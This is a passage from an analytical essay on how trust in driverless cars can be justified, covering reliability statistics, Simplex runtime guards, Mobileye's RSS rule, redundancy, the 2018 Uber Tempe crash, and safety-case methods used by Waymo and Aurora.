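A driving examiner can pass a learner after watching them drive for less than an hour, without asking how their brain recognises a cyclist. If society accepts this, requiring driverless cars to be explainable looks like a double standard. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* contains the same complaint about medicine, where doctors make some intensive care decisions partly by intuition. An interviewee in *I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms* said that many clinical experts "are black boxes too".

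A short driving test works, though, because it adds a little evidence to what the examiner already knows about people. A learner who stops for a man in a red coat will also stop for a woman in a green one, wants to avoid being killed, and has spent years learning what children, dogs and ice are like. A neural network that stops for the man might be responding to his red coat, and so might not stop for the woman.

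A reliabilist can accept this and still deny that anyone has to look inside the network. The examiner's background knowledge comes from long experience of other human beings, not from neuroscience. Examiners lack comparable experience of a new kind of driver, so it needs a much longer and more varied test. Crash figures such as Waymo's are meant to supply part of that experience.

A fleet also differs from a crowd of human drivers in that a single software flaw can make every car fail in the same way. Suppose 5,000 people drive through a flooded underpass, and each has an independent 1-in-5,000 chance of misjudging the water and having an accident. On average there will be one accident, and the chance of more than five is below one in a thousand. Now suppose 5,000 robotaxis run the same software, with a 1-in-5,000 chance that it contains a flaw that makes every car misjudge the water. The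 average is still one accident, but there is a 1-in-5,000 chance that all 5,000 cars will have one.

For this reason, an official who licenses a fleet takes a different kind of risk from an examiner who passes one learner, even if both can expect the same number of crashes. Thousands of cars with the same software also don't provide thousands of independent tests of it. Reliabilists would therefore assess the software version as a single driver, set a stricter standard for it, and increase the number of cars gradually. Shared software also has an advantage, because one correction can repair every car, and a regulator can take the whole fleet off a type of road in a day.

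### Reliable in which situations?

Every reliability estimate covers some class of situations, and the estimate can change greatly with the class. If a car makes a million trips and fails on 100 of them, its failure rate is one in 10,000. But if 1,000 of those trips passed through roadworks and 90 of the failures happened there, its failure rate at roadworks is 9%. Both figures are correct, but a passenger whose route goes through roadworks should use the second. Philosophers and statisticians call the difficulty of choosing the right class the reference class problem.

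Wu and Zhang trained a network to identify criminals from photos of men's faces, but they opposed any practical use of it. Nearly two in five of the men in their photos were criminals or suspects, whereas they put the rate in the Chinese population at 0.36%. At that rate, 36 of 10,000 ordinary men would be criminals, and the network would flag about 32 of them. It would also flag 7% of the rest, or roughly 700 innocent men. So even if the network worked as well outside the study as in it, a man it flagged would have only a 4.39% chance of being a criminal.

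The class can also be wrong because the people around the system behave differently. Durán discusses a network that predicted pneumonia patients' risk of death and rated those with asthma as low-risk. The prediction was statistically accurate because hospitals gave these patients more intensive treatment. A doctor who sent them home because of it could have killed them. A car's test record can mislead in the same way if a safety driver keeps intervening. This is a good reason for California to require a separate phase of testing without one.

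Durán responds to the reference class problem by saying that algorithms may be only "locally reliable". IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, though reporters found that IBM had exaggerated it. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations came close to the local doctors' best judgement. Reliabilists would therefore define the reference class narrowly and collect evidence within it, which an operational design domain allows them to do.

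Someone still has to decide which differences matter. In forensic face comparison, experts have to test the software on images that resemble those in the case in characteristics such as lighting, pose and resolution. Durán and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know which characteristics are relevant. Engineers can find some of them by comparing a car's failures in rain and sunshine, or on wide and narrow streets. But they can only compare conditions that somebody thought to record, and few people would sort test results by the colour of the kerb unless they suspected that the network was responding to it.

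### Whether understanding comes back in

Durán's indicators include expert knowledge of a system's design, assumptions and scope, and he describes both this knowledge and technical performance as necessary for reliability. A critic can argue that if nobody can establish that a car is reliable without such knowledge, reliabilism seems to implicitly require understanding.

The reliabilist can reply that the experts need to understand the car's behaviour, its failures and the evidence about it, but not the mechanism inside the network. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, distinguishes functional understanding of a system from understanding of its inner workings, though he considers functional understanding inadequate for many of the purposes people want explanations for. He also doubts that an accurate record and a clear explanation would together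 be enough to produce trust, because the decision to trust depends on a person's goals and willingness to take risks.

It's less clear how much expert knowledge the theory requires. In their forensic paper, Durán and colleagues say that strong grounds of one kind can make up for a lack of another, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that expert knowledge is necessary. Durán also accepts that an algorithm with no scientific theory built into it can produce justified results if experts check them afterwards. Doctors could still come to trust a drug proposed by such an algorithm after clinical trials.

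That approach is only partly possible for a car. Doctors can test a proposed drug for months before giving it to patients, but nobody can review a decision to brake before the car carries it out. Experts can approve the software after checking decisions from earlier trips, but they then need a reason to think that the next trip will be similar enough. Bloomfield and Rushby would ask for knowledge of the design, while a reliabilist would ask for more varied tests and keep the car out of untested conditions.

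Most people will have to take the experts' word for it either way. In *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025) use a mathematical model to show that an explanation can fail even between honest, rational people who share some knowledge, because they may run out of time before finding the shared idea that would connect the new one to what the listener already knows. Trust can then replace explanation, but they consider it inferior because the listener cannot apply the knowledge independently or adapt it to a new case. That limitation is acceptable for a passenger but not for an official deciding whether to approve the car for a new city.

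## The view that trust should rest on simpler safeguards around the learned part

People who hold this view trust a system because of a simple safeguard, so they need to understand the safeguard and the hazards it covers, but not the learned part. For example, a neural network could drive an airport shuttle along a dedicated track without anyone knowing how the network works. It might occasionally approach the last station far too fast, but the shuttle will still stop before the buffers as long as a simple brake controller always takes over in time. Limits on the speed and force of robots that work near people follow the same idea.

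### How the simple controller takes over

Engineers call the standard version of this design the Simplex architecture. A complex controller, which nobody has to prove safe, runs the machine in normal conditions. A simple controller, which engineers have verified, can keep the machine safe but may work slowly or uncomfortably. A decision module switches between them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) includes human pilots as complex controllers and gives the example of Auto GCAS, which stops aircraft from flying into the ground. Its simple controller performs one fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull upwards.

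On the shuttle, the cycle might repeat ten times a second. Sensors measure the speed and the distance to the buffers, and the network proposes a command, such as to accelerate. The decision module calculates what the shuttle's position and speed would be at the next check, and whether the brakes could still stop it before the buffers. If they could, the module lets the command through. Otherwise it hands control to the brake controller. The module can return control to the network once the shuttle is safe and stable again, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes.

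The difficult part is deciding when to switch. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states, in which the machine is within its safety limits, from recoverable ones, in which the simple controller can also keep it there. Suppose the brakes slow the shuttle at 2 m/s², so that it needs 25 metres to stop from 10 m/s. If it is travelling at that speed 20 metres from the buffers, its state is admissible, because it hasn't hit anything, but no longer recoverable.

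Switching at 25 metres would also be too late, because the module checks only every tenth of a second. In that time the shuttle covers another metre, and if the network is accelerating the shuttle at 1 m/s², the stopping distance grows to 25.5 metres. The module therefore has to switch at about 26.5 metres.

A wider margin is safer, but it makes the shuttle brake when it doesn't need to. If this happens too often, the shuttle's owners have a reason to turn the guard off. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that the approach depends on switching logic that is safe and still lets the machine perform well.

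The original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the simple controller and the decision module must both run correctly in every cycle. If an operating system crash stops the decision module, nothing will apply the brakes. Engineers therefore have to understand the computer that runs these safeguards as well as the physics of braking.

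Engineers may not have to verify the simple controller in advance, though. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replaced that step with checks that run during operation and use no information about either controller's internals. In one of their case studies, neural networks provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the controllers occasionally issued unsafe commands. The proof depends on the checks, so somebody still has to understand them.

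### How much credit the learned part gets

Bloomfield and Rushby place designs on a spectrum according to how far the argument for safety relies on learned components behaving well. At what they call the dependability end, the argument doesn't rely on them at all, so the system has to be safe whatever the network does. At the trustworthiness end, the argument relies on them fully because of how developers have trained, tested or restricted the network. Most practical designs would fall somewhere between. For example, a guard might use some machine learning if a simpler guard backs it up, and so on down to a guard that engineers have built and checked conventionally.

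A machine's place on the spectrum depends largely on how it perceives its surroundings. A drone that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace can be at the dependability end, because conventional navigation and guidance systems can measure its position and turn it back at the boundary. Sometimes the owner can make such a guard possible by changing how the machine will be used. For example, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running a shuttle on a dedicated track instead of among cars and pedestrians.

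A robotaxi has to share the road with people, so it depends on learned perception. If a guard takes its list of pedestrians from the car's main perception software, the guard can check every planned movement correctly and still let the car hit someone missing from the list.

The guard could instead have crude perception of its own, like the automatic emergency braking on ordinary cars. Bloomfield and Rushby see some promise in this but doubt that it covers enough. American researchers sorted 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories, and forward collisions make up only some of them. In tests by the American Automobile Association, emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and useless against cars crossing at intersections. Emergency braking would also do nothing to keep robotaxis out of the way of emergency crews, which dozens of them obstructed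 in San Francisco.

### A rule for following distance

A guard for a car also needs a precise definition of danger. The best-known one comes from Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and automated driving systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets out common-sense rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly, as mathematics, under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). A car that obeys RSS should never cause an accident, but it may still be in one, because a car boxed in on a motorway can't stop others from swerving into it.

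Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains that RSS is more about breaking safety down into checkable conditions than about how to drive. A learned planner can therefore choose any manoeuvre that meets those conditions.

The rule for following another car assumes that the car in front suddenly brakes hard, while the car behind takes a moment to respond and may even be speeding up in that moment. The minimum gap is

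d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v_r is the speed of the rear car, v_f is the speed of the front car, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates by at most a during the response time and then brakes by at least b. B is the hardest braking it has to expect from the car in front.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s before it starts to brake. It then needs another 55.1 metres to stop, while the front car needs only 25 metres. The rear car must therefore keep a gap of 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres.

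While the gap is larger than this, the rule doesn't restrict the planner. Once the gap is smaller, the car has its half-second to respond and must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this will never hit the car in front, provided the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. Researchers have also applied formal verification to the rule, checking such proofs with strict logical methods, as in *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023).

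People still have to choose the numbers used in the proof. On a wet road, where the rear car might brake at only 3 m/s², the required gap grows to almost 59 metres. Allowing for the front car to stop instantly would require 65 metres even on a dry road, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that traffic could not flow normally if everyone left that much space. They want regulators to set reasonable values. Regulators would then face much the same question as under California's standard of "unreasonable risk", but would have to answer it with specific numbers.

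### When the measured gap is wrong

Suppose the perception software reports a gap of 41 metres when the real gap is 31. The reported gap satisfies the rule, so the rear car drives on. The front car then brakes at 8 m/s² and stops. In the worst case the rule allows for, even if the rear car responds at once, the gap is more than nine metres too short, and the rear car hits the stationary car at about 31 km/h. The proof is still correct, but it applies to a 41-metre gap that didn't exist. If the software had missed the front car completely, there would have been no gap to put into the formula.

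Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore treat perception as a separate problem. They worry about misses, in which the software treats a dangerous situation as safe, and about ghosts, in which it reports a danger that isn't there and may brake hard in front of another car. Their target is one such mistake in a billion hours of driving. To reach it, they propose three perception systems, each built independently on a different technology, and a majority vote on whether the situation is dangerous.

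### Channels that fail together

Redundancy can make dangerous failures much rarer. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss an obstacle once in 10,000 cases, and the car is in danger only if both miss it. If their failures are independent, both miss it once in 100 million cases, because 1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000.

But some obstacles may be hard for both sensors to detect. If the radar fails in a tenth of the cases where the camera fails, the joint failure rate is 1/10,000 × 1/10, or one in 100,000. That is a thousand times higher than if the failures were independent. Testing the camera and the radar separately would not reveal the difference, because each sensor still fails once in 10,000 cases. Adding the radar still reduces missed obstacles by a factor of ten, but anyone who multiplied the two rates would expect a factor of 10,000.

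Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for some dependence between failures by assuming that two systems fail together at most c times as often as they would if they were independent. In this example, c is 1,000. They expect dependence to be limited because sensors have different weaknesses. Bad weather affects cameras, while stray metal objects can cause radar errors. Even in fog, which affects both cameras and lidar, the camera tends to miss objects and the lidar tends to report objects that aren't there.

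This is a good reason to expect fewer joint failures, but it doesn't establish a value for c. It also applies more to the sensors than to the software behind them, which could share a weakness if developers trained it on similar examples. The value matters a great deal because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use near-independence to argue that about 100,000 hours of data are enough to test each system separately, instead of a billion hours to test the whole.

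Bloomfield and Rushby call the multiplication "naive". They accept that diverse systems are generally more reliable than single ones, but see no feasible way to confirm that failures are independent, because joint failures are so rare that checking would take as long as the testing engineers hoped to avoid. Some situations are also hard to interpret. In San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her under a Cruise robotaxi, which then dragged her several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any training set would have included such a case, and add that difficult cases don't seem to become rarer as developers work through them.

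They would still use diversity, but would make weaker claims about it. Their model is the nuclear power station, which has several layers of protection, known as defence in depth. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes if the plant drifts towards the edge of its normal range, and a shutdown system stops it in an emergency. Engineers need very high confidence only in the shutdown system. The limitation system reduces how often the plant needs an emergency shutdown, which is expensive and disruptive.

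Suppose a driverless car has a learned driving system, a separate learned safety system and a conventional emergency brake. If the driving system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, the emergency brake would still stop the car abruptly, because it responds to any obstruction. The safety system can also act without identifying the object, and could have changed lanes earlier. In this design, the safety argument relies on the learned safety system only to make emergency stops rare enough to tolerate, which is much easier to show than that it prevents crashes.

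Engineers can also make a crude guard more acceptable by using it only where it works well. Bloomfield and Rushby propose very narrow operating domains, or micro-ODDs, each with its own guard. In heavy traffic, radar could trigger emergency braking. On a highway, cameras with conventional image processing could look further ahead and slow the car. A detector would recognise the current domain and select the guard, so engineers would also have to be sure of the detector. Bloomfield and Rushby think its task is fairly simple. A freeway lane closed by cones, the kind of place where Waymo's cars have had difficulty, would be a good test of that view.

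### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental automated driving system and a human operator at the wheel. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs what the software did.

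Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times before the crash. The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and switched between the two several times. It then classified her as a bicycle, briefly as an unknown object again, and finally as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it predicted that she would either stay where she was or travel along the next lane like ordinary traffic. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

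With 1.5 seconds left, the software planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds it detected that she was in the car's path and that steering would no longer work. Uber had built in a one-second delay before any emergency braking, so that the system could verify the hazard or the operator could take over. The company worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The system gave the operator no warning when the delay began.

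When it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer avoid the collision within Uber's braking limits, and the design did not permit hard braking just to make a crash less severe. The system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Volvo had fitted the car with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. According to the two companies, the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might have misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them.

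Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its own system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three. However, the simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally. It shows that the brakes could have prevented the crash if the system had recognised her in time, which Uber's perception software had failed to do.

The remaining safeguard was the operator, who was looking down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment and oversight of operators as contributing factors, and blamed both on the company's poor safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

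The case gives some support to guards. The car had detected an object for more than four seconds before the software recognised an emergency, so a guard that tracked anything moving towards the lane, whatever its class, might have had time to stop the car. But developers can lose the benefit of a guard they already have, as Uber did when it delayed one guard's response because of false alarms and disabled another because it interfered with the main system. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's emergency braking available during automated driving, kept the tracking history of reclassified objects, and allowed full automated braking to reduce the force of an unavoidable crash.

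### Separate checks on end-to-end models

Uber's software produced classifications that investigators could read afterwards, but many developers now use end-to-end models, in which one large network turns sensor data into a path for the car to follow. Marco Pavone, who leads research on automated vehicles at the chip maker Nvidia, said when the company launched its Halos safety system in 2025 that such models "preclude traditional compositional design and verification". Engineers can't verify the parts one by one and then combine the results, so safety depends more on a separate check.

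Nvidia's design resembles the Simplex architecture. In the software it supplies for the new Mercedes-Benz CLA, an end-to-end model does the core driving alongside what Nvidia calls a "parallel classical safety stack". A diagram in an Nvidia product brief shows the classical software doing its own perception, prediction and planning to produce a fallback plan. Safety guardrails are placed between the model and the controls, and the car follows either the model's validated plan or the fallback. Self Driving Cars 360 describes these guardrails as deterministic, rule-based functions that behave within defined bounds.

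NVIDIA claims that the two together make a car "predictable, verifiable and resilient". The claim is most convincing for the rules, because engineers can thoroughly test a rule that always gives the same output for the same input. But the following-distance example shows that a predictable rule can still fail if its input is wrong. The check therefore adds more if its perception makes different mistakes from the model's.

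The CLA's top safety award from Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, covers crash protection and driver-assistance features, but the programme does not measure how often the classical software catches the model's errors. Robotaxis may eventually provide better evidence. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes pairing its Alpamayo driving model with "independent safety checks", but Potter reported in October 2026, in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push*, that none of NVIDIA's European projects was yet a full commercial service.

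Mobileye is more sceptical of relying on one large model. Its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, argued in a talk in late 2024 that a network trained on human driving may learn bad habits, such as rolling through stop signs, because they are more common than the correct behaviour. Mobileye's account of the talk describes the company's system and Waymo's as combinations of several specialised parts, and contrasts both with Tesla's end-to-end approach. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes a mixture of end-to-end learning and purpose-built algorithms, in which RSS supplies safety principles that "don't need to be learned".

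Mobileye also checks its learned systems against one another. A majority vote works for yes-or-no questions, but three estimates of a lane's position might all differ. Mobileye instead uses a primary system to produce an answer, a guardian to check whether it is valid, and a fallback system to provide another answer if the guardian rejects the first. The result can be wrong only if at least two of the three fail. For example, the guardian might accept a misplaced lane from the primary system, or reject a correct one when the fallback's answer is wrong.

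Mobileye states as a theorem that if each system fails with probability at most ε, and the failures are independent, the combination fails with probability of the order of ε². If each system fails once in 10,000 times, the combination fails at most about three times in 100 million. If each pair fails together as often as the camera and radar did above, the combination could fail as often as three times in 100,000.

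To keep its systems separate, Mobileye built one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone, according to *True Redundancy*. *AV Safety Demands True Redundancy* claims that this separation can cut the data needed for validation from millions of hours to tens of thousands. Two cars that can each drive without the other's sensors are better evidence of diversity than two sensors feeding one program. However, the reduction in hours assumes that the two systems rarely fail in the same situations. To check this, Mobileye would have to count how often the radar and lidar system also failed in cases where the camera system failed.

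## The view that trust should rest on an argument open to challenge

Mobileye expects to need far fewer test hours because it assumes that its two perception systems rarely fail in the same situations. An assurance case would list this assumption separately, alongside any evidence for it. If the evidence were missing, a critic could notice within minutes and ask for a count of joint failures. An assurance case can draw on understanding, reliability and guards together, but people who want trust to rest on such cases insist that somebody writes down how the reasons fit together, and that competent people then try to find flaws in the argument.

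*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), which describes Waymo's method, uses the definition of a safety case from UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products. Under this definition, the argument that a system is safe for a particular use and setting must be convincing, sound and understandable. A correct argument that nobody could follow, and so nobody could challenge, would not meet the definition.

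### A small case about pedestrians

Suppose a company wants to show that its robotaxi yields to pedestrians at unmarked crossings, which are street corners where pedestrians have priority even without painted lines. The top claim has to be precise enough that someone could prove it wrong. "Yields" is too vague, so the company writes that on dry city streets, at up to 30 mph, the car stops before an unmarked crossing whenever a pedestrian is on it or waiting to step onto it.

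No single test could support that claim, so the engineers divide it into subclaims, beginning with the brakes. At 30 mph the car covers 13.4 metres a second. If it takes half a second to respond and then slows by 5 m/s², its stopping distance is

vτ + v²/(2b) = 13.4 × 0.5 + 13.4²/(2 × 5) = 6.7 + 18.0, or about 25 metres

where v is the speed, τ the delay and b the braking. The case therefore needs a subclaim that the car detects any pedestrian at the crossing while it is still at least 25 metres away. It also needs subclaims that the car then decides to stop, and that its delay and braking are as good as the calculation assumes.

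The engineers still have to explain why these subclaims are enough to establish the top claim. A critic can challenge this step even if every subclaim is true, for example by pointing out that the car must treat a corner as a crossing even when nothing on the road marks it. The engineers then add a subclaim about the map.

Next they attach evidence. Brake tests on a dry track support the stopping distance, and simulations support the decision to stop. For detection, the company has recordings of 3,000 approaches in which the car never missed a pedestrian. If future approaches are similar, this gives 95% confidence that the car misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000. A fleet that meets 20,000 pedestrians a day at such corners could still miss almost 20 of them. Because the number appears next to the claim, a reviewer can see that the company needs much more evidence.

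The case also depends on assumptions, such as a dry road. If rain reduced the braking to 3 m/s², the car would need almost 37 metres to stop, so detection at 25 metres would be too late.

Engineers usually draw cases like this as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. The two common notations are Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), which the London consultancy Adelard developed, and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), from the University of York. Their parts are similar but have different names.

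| In the pedestrian case | CAE | GSN |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects pedestrians from 25 metres | Claim | Goal |
| Why detection, decision and braking together are enough | Argument | Strategy, with a justification if needed |
| The 3,000 recorded approaches | Evidence | Solution |
| The car is on a city street with a 30 mph limit | Part of the claim, or a supporting claim | Context |
| The road is dry | Part of the claim, or a supporting claim | Assumption |

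GSN gives conditions their own symbols, so a reader can spot them quickly. CAE has fewer types of box and makes the reasoning between them more prominent. The choice of notation probably matters less than whether anyone examines the reasoning.

### A pedestrian behind a van

A reviewer now raises a defeater in which a van parked beside the corner hides a pedestrian until the car is 12 metres away. The car covers 6.7 of those metres before it starts to brake, and reaches the crossing at about 25 mph. The brakes work as promised and the detector responds as soon as it can, but the top claim is false.

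More recordings of pedestrians in plain view would not help. The company could keep the car away from streets with parked vehicles, which would exclude much of any city. Otherwise it has to change how the car drives. If d is the distance to the nearest point where a hidden person could step out, the car can stop in time only if its speed is no more than

v = b(√(τ² + 2d/b) − τ)

For 12 metres this gives 8.7 m/s, or just under 20 mph.

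The detection subclaim therefore has to change. The new subclaim is that the car either has a clear view of the whole crossing from 25 metres or has slowed enough to stop within the distance it can see. This needs support from two further subclaims, that the car recognises which areas its sensors cannot see and that the planner keeps the car within the speed limit in the formula. The evidence for these might be track tests with a real van and a dummy on rails. The 3,000 recordings stay in the case, but they now support only the part about crossings in clear view.

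The new version also has defeaters. Drivers behind may not expect a car to slow down at an apparently empty corner, so the company has to examine the risk of being hit from behind. A child could also run out from between parked cars only 5 metres ahead. For that distance, the formula gives a speed of 5 m/s, or about 11 mph, which is hardly practical past every row of parked cars. The company will probably accept part of this risk, and the case should record how much and who accepted it.

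A defeater can also weaken the evidence for a claim without showing that the claim is false. If the company made all 3,000 recordings in summer, the recordings give little reason to think the detector works on people in dark winter coats, though it might.

### Keeping doubts in the case

Older safety cases often gave only the reasons for believing the top claim. Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, also records the reasons for doubting it. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) summarises the method as three perspectives on a case. In the positive perspective, the people writing the case build a sound argument. In the negative perspective, they look for defeaters and try to resolve them. The residual perspective covers the doubts they could not resolve, such as the one about the child 5 metres ahead, which somebody must accept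 before the case is complete.

Assurance 2.0 also includes "confirmation measures", which use probabilities to express how strongly evidence supports a claim. A simple one compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. Suppose a good pedestrian detector passes a daylight test with adults in bright clothes 99% of the time, while a poor one passes 90% of the time. Someone who began with even odds that the detector was good should be only 52% confident after a pass, so a large set of daylight tests could look thorough and still give an official almost no useful evidence. If the test involves children at dusk, and a good detector passes 90% of the time but a poor one only 5%, a pass raises confidence from even odds to about 95%.

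Specialists disagree about how resolving a defeater affects confidence. Some think that fixing the van problem only restores the confidence people had before anyone mentioned it. Others think the case then deserves more confidence than before, because it has survived a challenge. One method based on the second view expresses confidence as the number of resolved defeaters out of the total, such as 11 out of 12. However, an author could split the van defeater into separate ones for a van, a lorry, a bus and a skip, resolve them all with the same speed limit, and so raise the score without making anyone safer.

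### What the standards add for learned systems

The methods described so far would suit a lift or a railway signal as well as a car. UL 4600 adds a minimum set of topics that a case for an autonomous product should consider, including ones developers easily forget, such as out-of-date maps and maintenance mistakes. It leaves the form of the argument to the developer and does not set a crash rate. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether claims in the case still hold once the cars are in service. For instance, the company could record how often its cars first detect a pedestrian from less than 25 metres away, and reopen the case if this happened more often than predicted.

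The University of York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) gives more help with the argument itself. It provides templates in GSN for eight stages, from defining the operating context to verifying the finished system. Near the top, the argument splits into one branch for the system inside its defined context and another for the system outside it, because a car may end up in conditions its makers never meant it to handle. In the pedestrian case, the second branch would have to explain what the car does if a dry street becomes wet halfway through a trip.

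Small black squares in the SACE diagrams mark places where the authors need a separate argument for confidence. One of these is the list of hazardous scenarios. The authors must argue that the list is good enough, as well as show that the car deals with every scenario on it.

SACE's top claim is that the system is "sufficiently safe throughout its entire operational life", but the guidance covers only work done before the system enters service. It also assumes someone has already found an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe".

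For learned components, SACE refers developers to a companion method, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems). AMLAS covers six stages: defining the component's role, setting its requirements, collecting data, training, verification and installation in the larger system. The pedestrian detector's role comes from the 25-metre subclaim. Its developers turn that role into requirements they can test on images, perhaps that the detector must find a child who appears only 80 pixels tall. They then have to argue that the training data include enough children, in enough positions and lighting conditions, and verify the network on images they did not use to develop it.

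AMLAS can't provide the complete specification that Bloomfield and Rushby found missing for learned components, but it requires developers to explain why they think their data are good enough. A reviewer who notices that the data contain no crouching children can then object before the car is used on the road.

### From a case to a release decision

Waymo does not publish its full safety case, but it has described the method. Favarò and colleagues write the case in ordinary language, in tables with columns for context, argument, evidence, limitations and counter-arguments. For each criterion the cars must meet, they argue that the criterion is reasonable and that there is credible evidence the cars meet it.

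*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve such criteria, several of which would apply at the corner with the van. In collision avoidance tests, Waymo compares its software with a benchmark such as a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard. These tests use conflicts that other people start, such as a pedestrian suddenly running out. A car that ignored a pedestrian's right of way would start the conflict itself, so that failure has to be covered by a different criterion, on obeying the rules of the road. Engineers turn the rules into testable requirements and estimate how often the cars comply. Another review collects notable encounters with pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users from all the tests.

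The specialist responsible for each method reports on the new software. A committee of senior leaders combines the reports into a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the decision. No criterion automatically outranks the others, and the reviewers weigh them by judgement because nobody can yet combine all the risks into one number. The board also decides where the cars may drive, how many miles they may cover and how quickly the new software reaches the fleet. For instance, it could start with a district where parked vans rarely block the view.

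The paper omits the targets the software must meet, so an outsider can follow the procedure but cannot check whether a particular release should have passed. Favarò and colleagues also warn that the criteria are not sufficient on their own, because they depend on processes the paper does not cover. They judge safety both by crash rates and by how a car behaves in particular situations, and call having to choose between the two a "false choice". Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) presents crash data as a later check on the predictions behind a release. By September 2026, Waymo (2026) was reporting on 270 million autonomous miles.

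According to Waymo (2025), the outside testing company TÜV SÜD spent several months auditing Waymo's safety case and remote assistance programmes. The auditors read policies, interviewed staff and confirmed that the safety case programme followed an industry guide and an international standard. Such an audit can show that Waymo follows its stated process for writing and reviewing claims, but it does not establish that the claims are true. A year later, California barred the cars from freeways after the incidents in construction zones. Without seeing the safety case, outsiders can't tell whether Waymo had listed a freeway lane closed by cones as an open or resolved doubt, or had not listed it at all.

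Aurora, which develops self-driving lorries, has published more of its argument. The top claim in its framework is that its vehicles are "acceptably safe to operate on public roads". Five subclaims support this: the vehicle is proficient in normal operation, fail-safe when something breaks, and resilient to misuse and unavoidable events; the company keeps correcting safety problems; and the enterprise as a whole is trustworthy. The last two are about Aurora as much as its lorries, which seems sensible because evidence about a vehicle is worth little if the people who collect it are careless or dishonest.

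Aurora selects claims from the framework for each kind of operation. In 2022, it needed about 200 claims for driving with an operator behind the wheel, almost 500 for driving without one, and about 550 for driverless vehicles that customers own and run (Aurora, 2022). It assigns each claim to a team, which must produce the evidence. A board of senior leaders and executives can then approve the case, add restrictions or postpone the operation. Aurora completed a case this way before it began driverless operations in 2025.

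The public can see the top four levels of the framework, but not most of the evidence that would show whether the claims are true. Regulators can ask to see more. At both companies, the people who make the final decision work for the company that wants to put the vehicles on the road.

### What gives practitioners confidence

Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people about how they come to believe that an assurance case is right. The interviewees had worked on real cases in industries including cars, aviation, defence and nuclear power, and had an average of 16 years of experience in assurance.

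All 19 relied on review by colleagues or independent experts, although one thought people put too much faith in it. Only five described a review in which someone checks at each step whether the subclaims support the claim above them. A reviewer who only checks spelling and layout could approve the first version of the pedestrian case without considering a van.

Twelve practitioners had used defeaters. One worked for a company that had written a safety case for every release of its product. The first time its staff deliberately looked for doubts, they found about 25 problems that the earlier cases had missed, and roughly a dozen were hard to fix. This account rests on one person's recollection. Practitioners complained that there is no rule for when to stop looking for doubts. Some worried that readers unfamiliar with the method would take resolved defeaters left in the final document as signs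 of a bad system.

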